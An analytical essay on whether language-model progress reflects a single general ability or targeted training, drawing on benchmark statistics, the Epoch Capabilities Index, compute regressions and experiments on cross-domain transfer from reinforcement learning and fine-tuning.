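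### How to put different tests on one scale

A score of 60% on one test may be less impressive than 30% on a harder one. Percentages also bunch together near 0% and 100%, where a model has little room to move. Statisticians often deal with the bunching by converting a score p into log odds, also called the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log odds of 0, 73% has log odds of 1, and 88% has log odds of 2. Scores below 50% have negative log odds, so 27% is −1. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log odds, and a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

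Item response theory deals with difficulty. Exam designers developed it to compare students who had sat different papers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and the slope a determines how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log odds back into a probability. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

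Epoch AI applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, the machine-learning coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 has log odds of 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37 on WeirdML, which is a score of 59%. On ARC-AGI its log odds are 0.97, which is 72%. A weaker model, with an ability of 140, would score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point difference in ability changes the score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

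The odds of success also grow faster on tests with steeper slopes. Those ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. If the bug-fixing test were twice as steep, a single ability could produce the twofold gap between bug fixing and complete business answers. Faster growth on a coding test is therefore not enough to show that models improved more at coding.

Several of the comparisons so far use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an overall index that grew out of a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Epoch uses models' benchmark scores to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare models released years apart. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and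 GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI.

The index can't show whether progress has been even across fields, because it gives each model a single ability score. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-term progress between fields, because the calculation rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that one company's models are, or used to be, better at mathematics than their general level would suggest.

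### One large component and one small one

Principal component analysis shows how many dimensions are needed to describe most of the variation in a table of scores. On a chart with coding scores on the horizontal axis and mathematics scores on the vertical axis, each model is a point. If the models that are good at coding are also good at mathematics, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is the longest direction at right angles to the first. With dozens of benchmarks the cloud has dozens of dimensions, but the procedure is the same. Each component is a weighted sum of the scores.

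In Epoch AI's table, the first component captures about half of the variation between models. Twelve benchmarks supply 80% of its weight. They include tests of science, programming, mathematics, games and computer-aided design. Their weights are all positive, between 0.19 and 0.30, so a model's position on this component is close to a plain average of its scores.

The second component is much smaller. It has positive weights on simulated office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights on video questions, a visual physics test and the hardest level of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test. The five models with the highest values are all Claude models, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. The lowest five include both GPT-5 and the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini, so this component reflects a model's relative strengths and weaknesses more than its overall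 capability. Epoch calls it "Claudiness", but it could equally describe what is unusual about OpenAI's models.

Even random numbers produce components, so Epoch compared its results with random tables of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, but the second was only borderline. Many scores were also missing, so Epoch kept only models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way may exaggerate both components. Averages from models of similar strength will tend to match a model's general level, and averages from other Claude models will make a Claude model look more like them than it is.

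Other researchers have found a larger first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounts for 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Krakauer's benchmarks all use written questions about knowledge, mathematics and programming, and Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. Epoch included tests of video and computer use, where the companies' models differ more.

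Zhu also checked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work form a separate factor, and found that they didn't. The study included four: GDPval, a test of command-line work and two tests of customer service. An average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on these benchmarks, and a description with three factors explained 81%. The three-factor version did worse when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, so the improvement is uncertain. A single number therefore explains most of the variation, at least for the kinds of professional task that someone has turned into a benchmark.

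A single number summarizes scores much less well when people take the same tests. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy, but skilled generalists score only 22% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore gave each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one, and predicted left-out scores better. However, only 6% of its table contained scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release probably improves on the last. Still, the contrast with people suggests that a single number fits language models partly because of how companies build them, and not only because of the tasks.

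### Why the correlation fits both worlds

Psychologists have argued about this question for more than a century, and Krakauer applies their debate to language models. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without it. If each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will rise together.

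Among language models, test scores also correlate because later models are better at almost everything. Suppose coding and law are completely separate skills, and a developer trains for each separately, raising both scores by ten points a year. Its five yearly models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on both tests. The correlation is perfect and one component captures all the variation, even though training on coding never helped with law.

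Researchers can remove this trend by comparing each model with the typical score for its release date. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall. So among models released around the same time, those that do better on one test still tend to do better on the rest.

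Scores on different tests could also rise together if each skill had to be trained separately. Some companies have far more money than others and can pay for more work on every skill, and a company may put more work into its flagship than into its budget model. Differences in model size also make scores rise together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted scores on a public leaderboard for the scale of each model, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. But if larger-scale training creates a general ability, this adjustment also removes some of the correlation due to that ability.

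If reinforcement learning has been raising a few skills separately, the first component should have shrunk since reasoning models arrived. Krakauer finds that it fell on a set of four tests, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so one unusual model could account for it. Zhu's figure from July 2026 is 79%, which does not suggest that the fall continued, though it comes from different tests.

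Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that most pairs of tests then correlate negatively, with an average correlation of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation hidden by the general factor, but the subtraction would produce this result anyway. All five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model with a positive remaining score on one test must therefore have negative ones on others, which for five tests makes the average correlation about −0.25.

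### Differences between developers

Comparisons between companies are more informative. If the deep explanation is right, a model's general level should predict its score on every test equally well, regardless of which company made it. If the contingent explanation is right, companies with different priorities should produce models with different strengths and weaknesses, and these should change when a company's priorities do. Slopes are less of a problem here because the companies' models are scored on the same tests. Finding no differences would prove little, however, since the companies compete for many of the same customers and may all be working on the same skills.

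Claude is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models, including recent ones, have done better at software engineering than their general level would suggest. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding, and a single ability can't easily explain such a lasting advantage. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level in the subject. Anthropic may have begun working harder on mathematics, or its other training may have begun to improve the models' mathematics too.

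*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares the scores of 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, and GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA science questions. The correlation between the two tests was 0.72, so a model's bug-fixing score accounts for about half of the variation in its science score. On average, models that scored one point higher in bug fixing scored about half a point higher in science. Google's main models averaged 5.5 points above this trend in science, and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below it.

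Amin also calculated a separate trend for each company and found a fivefold range, from 0.23 points gained in science per point in bug fixing for DeepSeek's models to 1.15 for Google's. Neither number is reliable, so the range is not good evidence that companies differ greatly in how far their progress extends beyond coding. Google's figure comes mostly from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early model with a low science score, and falls to about 0.57 without it.

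DeepSeek's figure appears to be wrong because Amin's table lists scores from a different test, MMLU-Pro, as GPQA scores. The table gives DeepSeek-V3 a GPQA score of 75.9%, higher than that of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek later built from it. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 75.9% as the MMLU-Pro score and 59.1% as the GPQA Diamond score. The table has the same error for the older V2.5, which DeepSeek reported at 41.3% on GPQA Diamond. With both corrections, DeepSeek's models gained about 0.67 points in science for each point in bug fixing, close to Google's corrected figure.

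The shortfall in Claude's science scores is more believable, because it resembles Epoch's result for mathematics. Differences in how each company ran its tests may partly explain it, since most of the scores are self-reported. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 84.2% on GPQA at its standard setting and 92.0% at its highest, without any new training. The shortfall has also disappeared from Anthropic's largest models, with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scoring about three points above the trend.

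Companies' models also differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version, which has 3,000 questions and scores accuracy and guessing separately. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In a September 2026 snapshot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43. It must therefore have answered about 24% wrongly, which makes its guessing rate nearly three quarters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and an accuracy of at most 65%, so its guessing rate was no higher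 than about 60%. The two models ran at different effort settings, which may account for some of the difference.

How often a model guesses doesn't track its general capability. In the same snapshot, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee less guessing either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from late 2025, reported that Google's model led the first version of the test mainly because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high.

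These results count against the strictest deep reading, but guessing is closer to a habit than an ability. A developer can reduce it by rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know, and a model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate. The wide range suggests that companies can shape this behaviour separately, but it doesn't show that law and coding are separate abilities.

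### How much does training compute explain?

If one thing does lift all the scores, an obvious candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure its contribution using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute as six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) times the number of tokens it trained on. They then fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam:

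log odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures techniques that spread across the industry, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log odds, which slightly more than doubles the odds of a correct answer. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between them. According to the equation, that growth should add 2.9 to the log odds, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Among all 809 models, compute explains only about 32% of the variation,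 and the developer effect explains 14%.

The frontier figure assumes that compute helps the largest models as much as it helps models on average. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times as much compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, 5,000-fold growth would add about 1.7, or roughly 70% of the rise. The compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are also outside estimates. Without those models, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, and growth in compute adds only 1.5. Compute was still the largest single contributor in each case.

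Targeting could matter more than the large role for compute suggests, because the calculation counts every token alike, whether it comes from a random web page or from mathematics text that a developer collected on purpose. Alibaba's trillion tokens of mathematics for Qwen2.5-Math would count as scale, even though the decision to train on them was clearly targeted. Companies that can afford 5,000 times as much compute can also afford more expert-written data and more staff, and the equation may attribute some of the resulting gains to compute.

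The study also provides little evidence about the period when targeting is most disputed. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, before most of the reported spending on RL environments.

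There are signs of targeting even in the earlier period. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Compute again explained about three quarters of performance at the frontier, but the developer effect was somewhat larger than on MMLU-Pro. Individual models also varied more. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile got 186 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. This would fit the results, because extra work on mathematics should raise some models' scores in that field well above those of others with the same compute.

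Compute would be a good predictor of benchmark scores whether it improves a single ability that raises every score or lets labs train models in many fields at once. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to keep compute fixed, change what a model trains on, and test it on tasks outside that training.

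## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

Training in one domain often improves performance in others, but how much depends on how similar the domains are and on the starting model. In some experiments, training on mathematics improved a model's coding or its answers to science questions, but not its answers about law or medicine. In others, it made the model worse at things it could already do. In most of these experiments, researchers train copies of one model on different material and give every copy the same tests.

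### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using only models whose developers had disclosed what they used for that training. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code, and knowledge-dependent fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the fields a model had been trained in and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

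These averages depend heavily on two coding models, which gained 30 and 25 points in coding. Without them, the average score fell by about 0.2 points in the fields the models were trained in and 3.7 points elsewhere. The two coding models come from the same project and differ mainly in size, yet outside coding the smaller one lost 23 points and the larger one gained 24. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they were trained in.

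Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge questions. Even models trained only on code gained more in mathematics (15.4 points) than in code (9.5).

Hu and colleagues then trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model themselves. They trained one on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 coding problems, and a third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and also improved at code, but it did so much worse on knowledge questions that its average outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. The coding copy also got worse at knowledge questions.

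Transfer in the other direction looked better. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved significantly at mathematics and held steady at code, but it got worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning uses most of the skills that mathematics requires. Another possibility is that the training taught this small model very little about law or medicine but gave it more practice at step-by-step reasoning, which helps most in mathematics.

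Some of the knowledge scores are too low to mean much. Before its training, one model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medicine. Guessing would score far higher, so the grader was probably failing to find an answer in most of the model's responses. The model's later fall to 1.3% is therefore not evidence that it lost medical knowledge.

The starting model also mattered. When Hu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on the mathematics problems, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other domains, about a fifth as much.

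### Why mathematics improves so easily

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems from each of six fields. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other fields. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks.

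The researchers think pretraining explains the difference. Qwen was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost anything may bring out abilities it already has. This is a version of the data explanation for uneven gains, in which abundant text would make a field easy to improve later, even through training in other fields. But the researchers inferred, rather than measured, how much of each field was in Qwen's pretraining data.

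Other researchers have raised Qwen's mathematics scores by rewarding its answers at random, so a rise in those scores after training on puzzles may be due more to Qwen itself than to the puzzles. The gains from training in other fields were also much smaller on AIME (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (code) than on basic tests of the same subjects, where scores clearly improved.

Training on harder problems raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics contests by about six points, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a basic coding test, by 9.2 points. Training for the best possible contest results may therefore weaken a model's other skills. Mixing fields seems to avoid most of this loss. A model trained on all six fields did about as well in each as models trained on only that field.

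### Skill or format?

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The table shows the change in its average score on each kind of test, in percentage points.

| Practised | Mathematics tests | Coding tests | Puzzle tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
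| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |

Training on code appears to help more with puzzles than with code only because of one of the two puzzle tests. The model scored 0.3% on that test before training and at least 18% after every kind of training, including mathematics. Before training, it probably couldn't format its answers as the test required, and any kind of training fixed that. On the other puzzle test, training on code lowered the score from 18% to 14%.

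Some losses are equally superficial. After the model was trained on one kind of puzzle, its score on a test of basic Python fell from 64.8% to 51.8%. It scored 64.4% when Li and colleagues asked the same questions using a different standard prompt, so it could still write the programs.

Frontier models have already been trained to lay out an answer, so the gains and losses measured in experiments on raw pretrained models are probably larger than a frontier developer would see from the same training.

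### How the same practice can help and harm

Some changes go beyond format. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's score on GPQA's science questions rose from 42.4% to 47.3%, while Gemma's fell from 38.1% to 35.9%. On a test of tool use, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The comparison isn't entirely fair because this version of Qwen had only been pretrained, while Gemma had also been post-trained.

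When the researchers compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, they found that it had narrowed its range of approaches. Across 16 attempts at each question it had used about 3.2 different approaches before training and 2.7 afterwards. They propose that reinforcement learning changes which approach a model chooses more than how well it carries the approach out. In an idealised version of their theory, training rules out the approaches that practice did not reward and keeps the rest in their old proportions:

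chance of a working approach after training = P(rewarded and works) / P(rewarded)

Both probabilities on the right describe the model before training. Suppose the model uses algebra 30% of the time, tries cases 20% of the time and rereads the text closely 50% of the time, and that mathematics practice rewards only algebra and trying cases. On a physics question that only algebra can solve, its chance of choosing a working approach rises from 30% to 60%. If it treats a contract like a mathematics problem, its chance on a question that requires close reading falls from 50% to zero. Real training doesn't shift the probabilities this far, but the example shows how practice could improve performance in one field and worsen it in another without erasing any knowledge.

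Training on worked solutions did more damage. After both models were trained to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model, each scored zero on one science test. But Qwen's score on GPQA, another science test, rose to 56.1%, so it had evidently retained its scientific knowledge. The zero may again reflect answers in the wrong format.

### Losses after targeted training

Some losses matter to users even though the model has kept the underlying knowledge. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (Raj, Maan and colleagues, 2026) studies a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages that was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, structured output, office tasks and multiple-choice questions. Its score on the MATH competition problems rose by 36 points, and it improved on most of the 34 benchmarks. But on questions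 about a passage in an Indian language, its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 36.5 to 17.2.

The model had mostly switched to answering in English, going from 8.7% of these questions before the training to 91.7% afterwards. The reward did not include anything for answering in the user's language. Early in training, answers in Latin script received higher rewards on average than answers to the same request in an Indian script, partly because the graders for structured output and office tasks readily accepted them. Someone who needs an answer in Tamil is still worse off, regardless of how much the model still knows.

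The gain in mathematics may also be partly superficial. When the model put its final answer in the required box, it was right 91% to 93% of the time, both before and after training. Much of the 36-point rise could therefore come from the model using the box more often. Its score on the 2025 AIME contest rose by only 1.5 points.

In a second run from the same starting point, Raj and colleagues added practice in Indian languages and a reward for using the right language. The second model answered 32.0% of the passage questions exactly, compared with 12.9% for the first, but it scored 13 to 14 points lower on LiveCodeBench and on the broad exam MMLU-Pro. Both models averaged 66.1% across 33 measures, so an overall index would have shown no difference between them. The researchers did each run only once and changed several things together, so they can't say which change caused the losses.

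*CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found losses that did not show up in average scores. It trained models that read both images and text, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on one field at a time. Scores on individual benchmarks outside that field fell by as much as 67%, while the average stayed flat because other benchmarks improved. When a constraint based on strings of random tokens was added to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, the worst loss in each run was between 0.1% and 9.1%. If the method also works on frontier models, developers could prevent most such losses without collecting any data on the abilities they want to protect.

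A model can even forget skills it is still being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes how this happens with a fixed set of problems. The model learns only from problems it solves on some attempts and fails on others, and which problems these are shifts as the model changes. Skills needed for the other problems can fade until those problems produce mixed results again. Replaying the model's old successes reduces this forgetting.

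In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three AI agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, chose training data for three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Over five rounds, the agents tried to improve the models in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance at the same time. The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

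In 24 of the 45 combinations of agent, model and field, the final model scored lower on separate tests than the model from the round with the best practice scores. In two of the nine runs the last round was the best, so their ten combinations could not show a drop. Chance alone would lower about half of the other 35, so the 24 drops are weaker evidence of decline than they seem. The mathematics results are stronger evidence, because all nine runs ended with a lower mathematics score than they began with, although the agents were trying to raise it. Badly chosen data can evidently make a model worse in the field they are meant to improve.

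### Practice without an answer key

If mathematics and code have improved so much because they are easy to check, training without a check should improve them less. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems with an automatic check, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests with rewards from a grading model trained on people's preferences.

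The chat copy did nearly as well as the mathematics copy at mathematics and code. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained model scored 71.6%, the mathematics copy 79.8% and the chat copy 79.2%. On HumanEval, both copies rose from 58.5% to between 82% and 83%. The automatic check gave the mathematics copy a small advantage on the hardest contest problems and a larger one on a second test of basic coding, where it scored 61.1% and the chat copy 56.4%.

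Transfer from mathematics to conversation was weaker. On a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, the untrained model won 26.5% of comparisons, the copy trained on mathematics won 64.2%, and the copy trained on chat won 79.4%. Measured in log odds, training on mathematics produced about two thirds of the gain from training on chat. The proportion was nearly the same on a second test of this kind.

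Two thirds is a lot of transfer from mathematics problems to conversation, though Yin and colleagues emphasise the shortfall. The figure may overstate the transfer a frontier lab would see, because a raw pretrained model has to learn the basics of answering a request, and any practice teaches those. The near tie in mathematics is similarly weak evidence, since Qwen improves at mathematics after almost any training.

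### Agents and larger models

Experiments with agents have mostly found more transfer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer will respond to an action, using only commands typed into a terminal. The model's prediction score rose by 14.2 points for terminal commands. It also rose by 11.8 points for web searches, 11.5 for software projects and 5.0 for a standard protocol that connects models to tools. These scores measure only prediction, and a model that can predict the result of a command may still choose the wrong command for a task.

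*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) divides terminal tasks into eight kinds. A model trained on four of them did as well overall as one trained on all eight, with no significant loss on the other four. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on about 2,000 simulated tool-use tasks. The model gained 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests of tool use, and its scores in mathematics, science and code held steady or rose slightly.

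Results for larger models are mixed. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), the Chinese model GLM 4.6 was trained in a simulated customer-support company. Its success rate on new tasks at the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks, about two fifths to two thirds of its gain at the company. But the largest outside gain was on a test of retail customer service, which resembles its training tasks, and Surge AI, which ran the experiment, builds such training environments.

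Two Chinese developers report conflicting results on whether training a model on coding makes it better at using tools in general. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 coding tasks and reports improvement at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning limited to code and web search did not improve the model on three tests of general tool use, but that training on a varied set of simulated tool tasks did. Both models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the conflict. The models had different prior training and were evaluated on different tests, and neither developer has tried the other's tasks on its own model.

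DeepSeek's result helps explain why developers buy training environments for so many kinds of office work. Those purchases would add little if coding practice reliably taught a model to handle a refund or update a customer record.

### Withholding the data for one skill

Researchers can also test for transfer by removing a skill's training data and measuring how much of the skill the model still acquires. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Both methods worked better on larger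 models.

This seems to strongly support the narrow claim, since models with far more training on everything else remained poor at medicine. But further training on less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining used brought the filtered models back to the level of unfiltered ones, and larger models needed a smaller share.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain how both results can hold. Their clearest example is replying to check in chess. A model is trained on games written as lists of moves and learns to predict each next move. They left every game intact but stopped the model from learning from some of its predictions in positions where the king was in check. They call this target thinning, and write f for the share of predictions in check positions that still count. The model gets the same games whatever f is,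 so changing f changes only how much it practices replying to check.

A model that has trained for longer will be better at most things, so the comparison also has to control for general progress. Marosi and Antal did this by comparing models with the same background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the thinned skill. Two chess models with the same background loss are equally good at predicting ordinary moves, so any difference in their replies to check comes from the missing training on those replies.

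The score for the skill is the probability that the model gives to legal escapes from check, as a share of what it gives to legal escapes and to moves that leave the king in danger. The researchers assume that its odds lie on a straight line between those of a model with full practice and one with none:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The support from other data, τ, measures how much of the skill the model picks up from the rest of its training, relative to what direct practice adds. It satisfies τ/(1 + τ) = odds(0)/odds(1), so if a model with no practice has 13% of the odds of a fully practised one, τ is 0.15. Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and taking the logarithm gives

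shift in log odds = ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ))

In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later, because models with full practice pulled further ahead of those with none. As a result, missing the same share of practice led to a larger deficit later in training. For a model that keeps a tenth of its practice (f = 0.1), the early shift is ln(0.25/1.15) = −1.53, which leaves it with 22% of the odds of a fully practised model. The later shift is ln(0.115/1.015) = −2.18, which leaves it with 11%.

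The thinned model can still improve while this happens. If the fully practised model's score rises from 90% to 98%, these shifts imply that the thinned model's score rises from 66% to 85%.

These shifts are for a single position, and they are 0.55 to 0.67 times as large in a score that pools easy and hard positions. The formula was very accurate for small chess models, with a typical error of 0.04 in log odds, and fairly accurate for naming the capitals of countries in 7-billion-parameter text models. For six other skills, its error was 0.26 to 1.7 unless the researchers fitted extra numbers to the data. The evidence for the widening itself is stronger, because τ fell with general progress in every skill they examined.

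### Learning the skill later

Marosi and Antal then gave the models the missing practice. The best chess models without it reached the target score with at most 0.8% of the tokens that a new model of the same size would need. Including the steps that restart training, they needed between 3% and 7.5%. Models also needed fewer tokens as they improved at everything else.

A well-trained model might learn any new rule easily, so the researchers made a control rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves in a fixed way. The scrambled rule was as hard as the real one for a new model to learn. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. General progress had therefore prepared them for this particular skill rather than only making them faster learners.

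At the first check of a new game, models trained only on games without a check ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Before seeing any checks, they could already recognise a good reply almost as well, but they hadn't learned that a player in check must respond to it.

The pattern also appeared outside games. Two 7-billion-parameter text models had never been trained to name capitals, but their final versions learned to do so with 1.1% and 1.8% of the usual data. Earlier versions needed 11% to 22%, and the earliest didn't reach the target. Another model was trained on only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on all the documents. It then closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens the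 other model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

### What each side can take from the chess models

The widening deficit gives some support to the view that gains are concentrated where labs focus their training. If a developer gives coding full practice and another field a tenth as much, the second field could fall further behind in log odds with every release, even while it improves. But the chess models learned much of what they needed from positions in which the king was not in check, and a tiny amount of practice with checks was enough to teach them the rest. This gives some support to the view that models improve at nearly everything.

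The two readings are compatible. General progress gives a model the basis for a skill, and targeted data brings the skill out, so a model might lag in a neglected field for several releases and then improve sharply after a small investment. Karpathy attributes a jump in chess ability to extra games in GPT-4's training data, which would fit this pattern. Targeting also becomes cheaper as models improve, so a developer could cover more fields for the same money.

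Two results limit how general the progress was. First, much of the help in learning to reply to check came from practice on closely related positions, in which a careless move would expose the king. When Marosi and Antal removed those positions, τ fell by 63%, compared with 19% to 33% when they removed random ones. Second, the final step was narrow. Practice at escaping from a knight's check, which no piece can block, raised the probability of legal replies to such checks from 57% to 90%, but the probability fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

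Bringing out a skill that a model is already prepared for with only a little training also requires suitable data. A program can list the legal moves in any chess position, but nobody has an equivalent record of which management decisions were right. A model could therefore be well prepared for management and still lack the data needed to bring out the skill.

### From these experiments to frontier models

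Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters and very little training. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the smaller model took about three hours on eight processors, and the first Indian-language run used 763 processor-hours. Frontier labs spend far more on reinforcement learning, and a model might learn general habits in the first few hours and specialise over the following months. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics run, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains in other fields grew during training, then levelled off.

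Training in one domain may also improve performance in others more when the model is larger. Results from the two coding models from the same project suggest this, but across all the model families that Hu and colleagues compared, gains in the trained domain grew more with model size than gains in other domains. The largest models in that comparison had 32 billion parameters.

Training on one field at a time also differs from frontier developers' practice of mixing many fields. Mixing reduced the losses in the small experiments and might increase transfer too. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that most open studies of reinforcement learning for agents train models in one field and report gains in that same field, so few results show whether skills spread to other fields, even for open models.

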